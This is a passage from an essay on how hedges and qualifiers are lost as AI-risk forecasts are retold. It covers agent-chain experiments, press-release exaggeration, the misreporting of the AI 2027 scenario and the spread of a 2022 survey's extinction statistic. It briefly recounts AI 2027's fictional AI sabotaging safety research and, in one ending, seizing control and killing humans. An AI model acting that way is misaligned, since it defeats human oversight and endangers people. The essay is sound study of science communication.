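Retelling made unreliable forecasts seem more credible and reliable ones less credible, until listeners could barely tell them apart. On average, the forecasts didn't seem more reliable after retelling. An estimate of AI risk that an expert calls a wild guess will therefore probably sound better founded when someone else repeats it, while an expert who sounds completely sure might come across as less sure.

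### When AI does the retelling

AI systems now also pass claims on when they summarize articles or send information to one another. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) sent a 195-word news article about library renovations through a chain of 100 steps. At each step, a fresh copy of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash received the previous message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They ran the chain 100 times.

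On average, fewer than nine of the 26 details the researchers tracked survived, though the name of the city always did. Hedges such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one step, and percentages disappeared within the first few steps in most chains. The lost details didn't come back when the researchers finally asked the model to write for a human reader.

A second experiment used ten texts about artificial sweeteners that gave the same facts with different degrees of certainty, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On a scale from 0 to 10, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended close to 4.4. The cautious texts became more certain and the most certain ones became less so, much as in the experiment with economic forecasts. In a third experiment, a text presented three views about how organizations should handle personal data, and on average fewer than one remained at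 the end.

The instruction to share the important parts encourages the model to shorten the text, and few real messages are retold 100 times. But most of the loss came in the first 20 retellings, and the hedges disappeared almost immediately, so a claim can lose its hedges without being retold many times.

### From "X argues that P" to "P"

Experiments with volunteers leave out much of what happens to a scientific claim, which also passes through journals, textbooks and organizations that want to use it. Ludwik Fleck, a Polish bacteriologist, wrote about this in *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact* (1935), a history of how doctors came to understand syphilis. Fleck distinguished a small circle of specialists from the larger circle of educated people who depend on them. Specialists write for one another in provisional and personal terms because they know how much is in dispute. Handbooks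 turn this into an impersonal system, and popular accounts leave out the details and above all the disagreements, so the knowledge looks simple and certain to outsiders. Fleck thought this affected specialists too, since they take their picture of other fields, and even their idea of what certain knowledge looks like, from popular accounts.

The French sociologist Bruno Latour observed a similar change during nearly two years in a laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), Latour and Steve Woolgar sorted scientists' statements by how qualified they were. The statements ranged from open speculation, through claims of the form "X argues that P", to plain "P" or something so familiar that nobody bothered to state it. A claim became a fact as other scientists stopped attaching a name or a doubt to it. Critics could reverse the process by putting the name back.

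Dropping "X argues that" is often reasonable when others can test the claim. The laboratory that Latour observed had helped to establish the structure of a hormone, and other chemists could make the molecule and test it. Nobody can test a p(doom) this way, and people can stop saying "Hinton guesses that" without anyone having learned more about the danger. Repeating the bare statement may then make it even more convincing, an effect psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

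In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the people who designed and tested the systems had many doubts about the missiles' accuracy, because they knew which assumptions the figures rested on. Opponents of the missiles and supporters of rival weapons also had doubts. The people in between believed the figures most. They were committed to the programme and used its results but hadn't produced them. MacKenzie called this the "certainty trough", because uncertainty is high at both ends and low in the middle.

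Intelligence reports can also lose their qualifiers. Graeber and colleagues cite a review by RAND, an American research organization, of the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons. The summary left out several qualifiers that were in the full estimate, and officials treated the conclusions as more definite the further the draft went up the chain of command.

For AI risk, the certainty trough suggests that politicians, investors and campaigners who use an estimate will be surer of it than the person who made it. That fits Hinton's description of such figures as gut feelings. But this is only a tendency, and in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found that climate modellers could be less alert to the weaknesses of their models than some of the scientists who used them. AI experts can be very certain too, and Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% would sound like a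 certain prediction even to someone who heard it directly from him.

### Who does the exaggerating

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, examined whether journalists are to blame for exaggerated science news, as people often assume. They compared 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading British universities, and 668 news stories about the same studies, with the published papers. They counted three kinds of exaggeration beyond what the paper said: more direct advice to readers, a stronger causal claim from a study that found only a correlation, and conclusions about people from a study of animals or cells.

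| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causes | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press release. Scientists usually help to write these releases and approve them before they go out, so Sumner and colleagues assign most of the responsibility to the scientists. Their study can't prove that journalists copied the exaggerations, because something in the paper might have led both the journalists and the writers of the release to exaggerate. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015. They found the same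 strong link between exaggeration in releases and in news for claims about causes and for conclusions about people, but no link for advice. They suspect that the measure of advice was faulty, since it counted a sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate as an exaggeration if the paper hadn't included one.

Exaggerating a press release may not bring it more coverage. Neither of these studies found a significant difference in how often exaggerated and other releases made the news, although Bratton and colleagues mention a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to.

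The same research gives some reason to hope that qualifiers can be kept when a claim is passed on. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined press releases from leading journals as well as universities. Only about 15% of the relevant releases contained a caveat about their advice or their claims about causes. When a release did, the odds of a caveat in the news story were more than nine times higher. There was no sign that caveats made journalists less likely to cover the study. Unlike someone retelling a forecast from memory, a journalist with a press release can look at the caveat while writing.

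Many statements about AI risk reach the public through interviews or social media, without a press release. Reporters then work from the expert's own words, so a caveat that the expert leaves out is unlikely to appear in the story.

In *The Dominant View of Popularization* (1990), the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner argued that no clear line separates producing scientific knowledge from popularizing it, because scientists also simplify when they talk to colleagues in other fields, apply for money or summarize earlier work. He was objecting to the usual account, in which scientists produce accurate knowledge and popularizers simplify it at best and distort it at worst. His example was an estimate by the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto, who in 1981 attributed about 35% of American cancer deaths to diet, with a range from 10% to 70%. Some later writers, including scientists as well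 as journalists, repeated the 35% without the range.

Hilgartner also thought that the usual account suits experts, because they can simplify when it helps them and complain of distortion when someone else's simplification doesn't. This criticism applies to an AI researcher who tells an interviewer only "10%" and later protests that the press ignored the conditions, but not to one who stated the conditions and had them cut by an editor. Telling the two cases apart requires checking what the expert originally said.

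### What to expect for the six qualifiers

None of these experiments used a forecast about AI. If their results carry over, the six qualifiers should fare differently.

| Qualifier | What will probably happen to it | Grounds for expecting this |
|---|---|---|
| Whose view | A famous name may stay, but "in my opinion" will go | Scientists drop "X argues that" from accepted claims. In the AI chains, people's names lasted longer than quotations and hedges |
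| Exact event | The general danger stays, and the definition goes | The triclosan chains kept the alarm and lost most of the facts |
| Time limit | Often lost, though a striking year may stay | About a third of dates survived the AI chains, and fewer durations did. Sharpening favours a few vivid details |
| Conditions | Probably lost | No direct test. They take extra words and complicate the story |
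| Spread | One number replaces a range, and one view replaces several | The cancer estimate lost its range, and the AI chains lost most of the competing views |
| Basis | Lost first | About 90% of the information on reliability went in a single retelling |

The evidence that qualifiers are lost is strongest for the basis of a claim and weakest for its conditions, which none of the studies examined separately. Much of the loss probably happens early, between the expert and the first few people who repeat the claim.

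Whether listeners will pass on the percentage is harder to predict, because they can understand it in two ways. Some may take "AI will wipe out humanity" as the forecast and "10%" as the speaker's confidence in it. The economic experiments suggest that these listeners will often repeat the forecast without the confidence, which produces oracular certainty, the impression that an expert has foretold what will happen. Others may take the 10% as the main point. They will probably repeat the number without saying that it was a guess, so it will sound like a measured risk to the next listener.

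## How the AI 2027 scenario was reported as a dated prediction

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published AI 2027, a story in which AI becomes far more intelligent than people by the end of 2027. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of humanity. He had never predicted such a date, but some of the authors' choices made the mistake easier to make.

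### The story and its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows an imaginary American company called OpenBrain month by month. In early 2027 its AI can do nearly all of the company's programming. This speeds up research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. By December the company has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every mental task. China has stolen an earlier model and is only a few months behind. When OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

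AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the developers race on, the AI gains control of almost everything, and in 2030 it kills nearly all humans with a biological weapon. In the other, they slow down and switch to a safer kind of AI, and people stay in charge. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that a single ending might have made the authors seem more confident than they were. They thought the race ending was more likely, but they didn't think that AI with the wrong goals would necessarily kill everyone. Lifland said many of them put the chance of that close to 50% at the time, though his own figure is now lower. The particular goals they gave the AI in the story had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

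AI 2027 describes itself in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Its foreword calls the scenario a "best guess" and gives "predictive accuracy" as the goal, but also calls it "one of many possible futures". AI 2027 calls the task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go. A note partway through the story warns that everything after 2026 is much less well grounded. The scenario has AI going from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks within about a year, but AI 2027 considers it plausible that this would happen up to five times faster or slower, which means anything from ten weeks to five years.

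Kokotajlo and Lifland had forecasting records that gave people a reason to listen. Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario in 2021 that anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting project run by RAND. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the new scenario to make it more engaging, and his *Introducing AI 2027* presented it as the sequel to Kokotajlo's earlier one. Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks, by the project's own count.

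Some of the first coverage made clear that AI 2027 was a scenario. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called it "a detailed fictional scenario" about what "could happen".

### Why the authors chose 2027

When the team began its first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence was 2027. The team uses the term for AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. By publication, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded.

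AI 2027 kept its story in 2027 partly because moving it would have meant rewriting a nearly finished draft. Kokotajlo led the project, and the other writers had agreed that it should represent his view instead of a compromise. They all still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years, or close to it. Lifland has since said the scenario's pace was at roughly his 80th percentile, meaning he saw about a 20% chance of AI advancing at least that fast.

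When AI 2027 was published, no author's median was 2027. On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a paragraph to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". A forecast's mode and median can be far apart.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
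|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% | 5% |
| 2026 | 12% | 17% |
| 2027 | 18% | 35% |
| 2028 | 16% | 51% |
| 2029 | 12% | 63% |
| Later | 37%, spread over many years | 100% |

The mode is 2027, the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, with an 18% chance. The median is 2028, the year when the total chance passes 50%. Someone with this forecast can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year and also say that AGI probably won't arrive by the end of 2027, since the chance that it will is only 35%. A headline that gave 2027 as the predicted date would have an 82% chance of being wrong.

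Another problem is that a detailed story has to specify what happens at every step, and if it takes the most likely option each time, it will finish too early. If a project has ten steps and each has a 20% chance of a serious delay, the most likely outcome at each step is no delay, but the chance of getting through all ten without one is only 11%.

Lifland described a similar problem with dramatic events. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, an author who always picks the likelier option will leave it out every month, even though the chance of at least one such event over three years is 67%. He thought the team should probably have included more of these events, but each would have given critics another implausible detail to attack. A scenario can therefore be a reasonable picture of how things might go without being the most probable sequence of events or having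 the most probable end date.

### The January 2026 coverage

At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model, which gave later dates than the scenario. AI Futures Project lists four of the headlines that followed:

- "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity" (Guardian)
- AI "could be last technology humanity ever builds", in the words of an expert whom the headline linked to a "doom timeline" (Independent)
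- "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", followed by the news that he had revised his forecast (Inc)
- An AI expert reveals "exactly how long is left" before humanity's "terrifying end" (Daily Mirror)

The Guardian's headline kept the word "possible", but "delays" suggests there had been a schedule. Inc's headline is wrong about the event, the date and the probability. In the scenario, 2027 is the year in which AI surpasses people, and humanity dies out three years later, in only one of the two endings. The Mirror promised an exact answer, although the forecasters had written that they didn't know. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking the timeline for humanity's end.

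The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* was much more careful than its headline. Someone who read to the end would have found almost every qualifier. The article described 2027 as the "most likely" year for AI to automate coding, said that humanity was destroyed "in one outcome", and quoted Kokotajlo as saying that his timelines had already been longer than 2027 when the scenario came out.

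The expert in the headline was Fazl Barez, not Kokotajlo. Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, had no part in the scenario and told the newspaper that he disagreed with its timeline. He had said that AI "could potentially" be the last technology if people don't work out how to make it safe. The headline left out this condition and attached his phrase about the last technology to a "doom timeline" that he rejected.

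Another retelling, by TechCentral.ie, said one possible outcome of the scenario was that AI would wipe out humanity by the mid-2030s, although *AI 2027* put this in 2030. The article still included the solar farms and data centres that replaced people, much as a few vivid details survived in the experiments on rumour.

### The errors the authors listed

AI Futures Project sorted the mistakes into three groups. The Guardian, Inc and the Mirror implied that the authors were once confident that some AI milestone would be reached in 2027. The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Mirror compared the old mode (the most likely year) with a different kind of figure from the new model. The same four treated the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although the dates came from Lifland's settings.

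The second mistake is the hardest to see. The figures on the website came from running the model once with every setting at its median, which often doesn't give the median date. Suppose a project has two independent stages, each equally likely to take one, two or six years. The median for each stage is two years, so a run with median settings gives a total of four. But the nine equally likely combinations have totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, so the median total is seven. The single run comes out three years too early because it ignores the chance that a stage takes six years.

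The medians in Lifland's own forecasts also can't be added or subtracted as if they were fixed dates. In the interview he gave a median of 2032 for the automation of coding and about 2035 for AGI, but his median for the time between the two events was only about 1.25 years.

The size of the reported delay depended on which figures a journalist compared. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the beginning of 2035. The year each man thought most likely hardly moved, staying around 2028 or 2029. The Independent reported a delay of about three years, close to the change in the medians, but it also gave the old scenario's date for superintelligence, late 2027, alongside the new model's, 2034. From those dates, a reader could infer a delay of more than six years.

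AI Futures Project was partly to blame for this. It admitted that the comparison was "tricky" because it hadn't given its old medians or its new mode much prominence. A reporter who wanted to compare medians with medians, or modes with modes, would have had to search for the numbers. The third mistake was easier to avoid, since the website showed whose settings the graph used right next to it. But Kokotajlo is much better known than Lifland, and the project has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default to prevent the confusion.

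### A forecast that moved in both directions

The experts' medians for AGI had also been changing for years, so a headline about a delay gives the false impression that they had one date and then backed away from it.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
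| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median in 2018 was about 2070, according to his colleague's reconstruction. It then moved earlier by some forty years, before moving later by three or four. Lifland's median moved earlier by almost thirty years, then later by about four.

The delay didn't last. By April 2026, three months after the headlines, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automation of coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his by a similar amount, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that the measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland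 and Kokotajlo raised that preliminary figure to about 75% in July.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts would from then on assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, for example without a government stepping in to slow it down. The team's supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but the team hadn't thought much about them, and some members had been assuming there would be none.

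This condition can change a date considerably. Suppose there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2029 if nobody slows development down, and a 30% chance that governments will slow it enough to prevent AGI by then. The overall chance of AGI by 2029 is then 35%, so the median moves from 2029 to some later year. No journalist could have reported the condition properly in January, because the forecasters hadn't settled whether it applied.

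The latest forecast, from 10 November 2026, is much more alarming. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. This is roughly AI so good at research that a company would do better with it alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest in the group, had given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. The forecasters' probabilities of AGI before 2028 now range from 35% to 65%.

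They changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was about five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Several simpler methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

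People other than the authors also revised their views. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a round-up of reactions to the METR report, that Paul Christiano now sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. The round-up also has a section on the many sceptics.

The November forecast doesn't make the January headlines right. In the interview, when the January figures were still the latest official ones, Lifland thought that Kokotajlo gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Readers who knew that figure would have considered AGI in 2027 unlikely but quite possible, and could have raised the probability when the new evidence came in. But anyone who had learned only that the experts had moved the date to 2034 would have had to conclude twice in a year that the experts had been wrong.

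Lifland and colleagues stated the new condition in the body of their post: the forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also called for the companies to pause or at least substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI, so they hope the condition won't hold. The condition is therefore essential to their message, but it isn't in the title, which continues "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". "After All" also suggests that the team had originally predicted 2027, an impression it had tried to correct in January.

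Nine days later, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported for Defense One on experts' expectations of superintelligence. The headline, that it "may arrive as soon as next year", is more careful than the forecasters' own headline because it keeps the uncertainty and presents next year as the early end of a range.

### Did the authors invite the misreading?

Critics of the scenario blamed its title, its format and the models behind it. Lifland said in the interview that the title had "obviously" helped focus people on the date, more than the team had expected. He thought this was partly good, because many readers came to accept that AGI could arrive soon, but some fixed on 2027 exactly or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median forecast.

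Several people asked why the authors hadn't set the story in 2029 or 2030, between their medians. One worried that if 2027 passed uneventfully, the public would conclude that the whole field was always wrong. Lifland replied that a scenario needn't follow the median, as long as it falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and its authors are open about the choice. Others defended an early date, arguing that people should hear about a serious danger that could come sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't. That is a good reason to write such a scenario, but Lifland's condition is demanding, and the team met it properly only with the paragraph it added more than seven months after publication.

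The objection to the format is that the scenario looks like research. It came with almost 200 pages of supporting material, including graphs, statistics and probability distributions. One critic accepted that it had enough disclaimers but argued that adding more wouldn't help, because the document's precise, academic appearance contradicted them. The January headlines are some evidence for this, because they appeared about six weeks after the new paragraph in the foreword. But many people had formed their impression of the scenario long before that, and a journalist writing about the new model had little reason to reread the old foreword.

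The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal and examined the computer code. One of the forecasting methods extrapolated METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, in terms of the time it takes a person. Lifland recalls giving about 45% of the weight to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling of that length takes less time than the one before. In the version that titotal examined, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less:

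4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The doublings never take more than 45 months in total, however many there are. The curve therefore reaches infinity in less than four years, whether AI starts with tasks that take a person 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. So for almost half of the forecast, AI's current ability had little effect on how late the predicted date could be.

Lifland's defence is that AI will eventually be better than people at tasks of any length, at which point the measure has to become infinite. He concedes that it is very hard to say what shape the curve should have before then. To show how much the shape matters, titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit the available data, with forecasts for superhuman programming ranging from less than a year away to never.

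Titotal also found that a graph the authors had shared as their prediction didn't come from the model. Lifland had meant it only to give a rough idea, and agreed that it wasn't representative. He and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 reward for finding mistakes and corrected some of them. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2033 that summer, partly because of corrections to the model. The two still maintained that superhuman programming by 2027 was a serious possibility and that nobody had produced a better forecast. Titotal's article deliberately offered no alternative model. It advised readers not to base life decisions on models like this one, and to look for plans that would work under many different futures.

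These are mostly criticisms of the forecast, and a sounder model wouldn't have prevented the headlines. If the authors had derived the invented forecast above from perfect data, 2027 would still have been the most likely year, and a newspaper could have reported it as the predicted one. The model's weaknesses matter because readers who saw the graphs could easily think the date had been calculated, when it depended heavily on the authors' intuitions.

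Lifland has accepted much of this criticism. Replying to another critic, he wrote that the team probably should have made its uncertainty about the dates clearer at publication, or taken the time to move the story to a later year once Kokotajlo's median changed. He also agreed that the forecasts of how quickly AI would improve rested on guesswork, and that their summaries should have said so more plainly. He had hesitated to add a stronger disclaimer because he feared many readers would then dismiss work he considered informative.

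AI 2027 is therefore partly responsible for the belief that its authors had predicted AGI in 2027. The year was in its title, the authors' medians weren't prominent, and an important condition went unstated until August 2026. As in the studies of health news, some of the qualifiers were missing or hard to find before any journalist was involved. But the newspapers added the claims that humanity would end in 2027 and that the authors knew exactly how long it had left. Nothing the authors published supports either claim.

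Lifland hoped to avoid the problem in future partly by setting scenarios further ahead. The AI Futures Project's next major publication, in the summer of 2026, was called *AI 2040*.

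## How repetition turned a survey result into a fact

The journalists who covered AI 2027 changed its forecast when they retold it. Even an accurately repeated claim can become more convincing than its evidence warrants, because listeners tend to believe what they have heard before and to count each repetition as new support. Both tendencies may have helped convince people of the best-known statistic about AI risk, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction. The statistic comes from a single survey in 2022, and some of its critics then spread a different mistake.

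### Why familiar claims seem truer

Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first demonstrated the illusory truth effect in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977). In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, they gave college students 60 plausible statements, some true and some false, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how sure they were that each was true. Twenty statements appeared in all three sessions, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7. The ratings of statements that students saw only once stayed about the same across sessions.

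Alice Dechêne and colleagues combined 51 studies in *The Truth About the Truth* (2010) and found that repetition raised ratings by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a moderate effect. In the 1977 experiment, repetition moved the students' ratings from near the middle of the scale to a little above it, so they leaned towards believing the statements but weren't sure of them.

The usual explanation is that people find a familiar statement easier to take in and mistake this ease for a sign of truth. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues showed students false statements, for example that a sari is the short, pleated skirt worn by Scots. Repetition made these statements seem truer even to students who gave the right answer on a separate test. The students apparently judged the statements by their familiarity instead of checking them against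 what they knew.

Qualifiers may not help much either. Matthew Stanley, Brenda Yang and Elizabeth Marsh found in *When the Unlikely Becomes Likely* (2019) that qualifying a claim didn't influence how true people later judged it to be. Someone who has often heard that AI "might" wipe out humanity could therefore find it a little more believable that AI will. Most of this research uses trivia, though, and people may treat a claim about their own extinction with more care.

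### How ten sources can be worth one

Hearing a claim again is sometimes good evidence for it. Suppose someone thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, then hears it from a source that is twice as likely to make the claim if it's true as if it's false. The odds go from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18%. If ten such sources make the claim after looking into it separately, the odds double ten times and the probability reaches 99%. But if the other nine are only repeating the first, they would have done so whether or not the claim was true, so the probability should stay at 18%.

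In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil tested whether people distinguish between several independent sources and one source repeated. Participants read several articles about the future of Japan's economy. In one version, the articles that agreed relied on different original sources, and in another they all relied on the same one. Participants were equally confident in the conclusion in both versions, even when they had just said that independent sources were more believable.

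In a later study, *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2022), Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes partly defend these participants, who may have doubted that the different sources were independent. When the experimenters made the independence clear, people trusted separate sources more than one repeated source. Newspaper readers are seldom told whether sources are independent, because a journalist who cites a survey has no reason to mention that other columnists cited it too.

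Most opinions are neither completely independent nor copies of one another. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out what such opinions are worth in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity. Each expert's error has a variance of σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the experts' average is then

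σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

For independent experts it would be σ² ÷ n. Comparing the two shows how many independent experts the group is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten opinions with a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.2 independent ones, since 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2. Adding more people hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 1.25. Ten newspapers that quote the same survey have a correlation of 1, so together they count as one source.

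The formula also applies to the people who answer a survey. AI researchers read the same papers and learn from the same teachers, so if they are wrong about AI risk, many of them are probably wrong in the same direction. Nobody knows how correlated their errors are. If the correlation were only 0.1, a survey of 2,778 researchers would still be a good measure of their opinions, but as evidence of how dangerous AI is, it would be worth about ten independent opinions.

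### "Half of AI researchers"

AI Impacts is a small research project, led by Katja Grace, that studies the future of AI. It first surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and had 352 respondents. For the second round, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the team emailed about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. They received 738 replies, some incomplete, for a response rate of 17%. The team warned in the questionnaire that many questions involved "substantial uncertainties" and asked for people's "current best guesses".

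For one question, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%. Of the respondents, 48% gave it at least 10%, and a quarter gave it 0%.

AI Impacts also asked random subsets of the respondents more specific questions. It asked one group for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median of the 149 answers was 5%. It asked another group for the probability that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and the median of the 162 answers was 10%.

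These two medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them combined. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be due to chance in who was in each small group, or that people might have found the more specific story easier to believe, a bias psychologists call the representativeness heuristic.

The 10% figure became famous. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who run the Center for Humane Technology, used it in their talk *The A.I. Dilemma* in March 2023. Later that month they repeated it in a *New York Times* op-ed they wrote with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In April the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, used it in an essay for a news magazine.

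| Version | Whose view | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, summer 2022 | 162 respondents | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, because humans can't control AI | median 10% |
| Harris and Raskin's talk | 50% of AI researchers | Extinction, because humans can't control AI | 10% or more |
| Op-ed with Harari | half of over 700 researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | 10% or more |
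| Tegmark's essay | half of AI researchers | Extinction from AI | at least 10% |

The talk stayed close to the wording of the question, but it left out disempowerment and attributed the answers of 162 people to the whole profession. The op-ed put disempowerment back but described the respondents as "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". AI Impacts had written to people who had published conference papers, and they needn't be eminent or connected to those companies. The description suited the op-ed's opening question, which was whether readers would board a plane if half of the engineers who built it saw a 10% chance of a crash.

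The op-ed also dropped the words about losing control, which turned a 10% chance of extinction from uncontrollable AI into a 10% chance of extinction from AI in general. AI Impacts had asked about the general risk separately, and the median answer was 5%. Harari, Harris and Raskin's inference was logical, since the general risk should be at least as high as the risk from uncontrollable AI, but the answers to the general question contradicted it.

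None of the three later versions mentioned that a quarter of respondents had answered 0% to the broader question, or that AI Impacts had asked for guesses. AI Impacts also shortened the result itself. In its first announcement, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), one item began "P(extremely bad outcome)=5%". The explanation followed immediately, but anyone who copied only the beginning would have left out whose estimate it was.

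AI Impacts lists ten notable citations of the 2022 survey. Five are in *The New York Times*, and others are in *The Economist*, Bloomberg, Vox and Politico. A well-informed reader in 2023 could easily have seen the survey cited in four or five respected publications and concluded that evidence was accumulating. The closest thing to a second source was a separate survey of machine learning researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which found a median of 2% on a similar but not identical question.

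### The mistake in the rebuttal

In April 2023 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell published a fact-check, *Do half of AI researchers believe that there's a 10% chance AI will kill us all?* She traced the statistic to the survey and pointed out how few people were behind it. The question about control had 162 respondents, and half of that is 81. Her point is a fair reply to anyone who suggests that hundreds of researchers answered that question this way.

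Other critics went further and took the small numbers to mean that most respondents had skipped the extinction questions, perhaps because they found them silly. Grace replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The survey has far more questions than one person could answer in 15 minutes, so the team gives each person a random selection. Most people who didn't answer a particular question had never seen it. In the 2023 survey, which used almost the same method, an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end.

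A random subset makes a result less precise but doesn't bias it. With 162 answers, the margin of error on "half" is about 8 percentage points, so the true share among everyone who took the survey would probably be between 42% and 58%. The people who took the survey may still differ from those who ignored it.

The count of 81 people also leaves out the broader question about good and bad outcomes, which 559 people answered in 2022. About 270 of them (48%) gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance. This supports Harris and Tegmark better than the question they seem to have used, but the broader question covered outcomes "such as" extinction, not just extinction itself, and respondents were answering on the assumption that machines come to outperform people at everything.

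Like the original claim, the rebuttal was easy to repeat because it was short and true. "Only 162 people answered" leaves out how AI Impacts chose them. A reader who knew both slogans might have thought one side was lying, when both numbers were accurate but were repeated without the context needed to interpret them.

### Four ways to ask, in 2023

AI Impacts answered the complaint about small numbers most convincingly by repeating the survey. In the autumn of 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results. The new survey added a version of the extinction question that asked about the next 100 years, and everyone who reached the extinction questions saw one of the three versions.

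| Probability of | 2022 answers | 2022 median and mean | 2023 answers | 2023 median and mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
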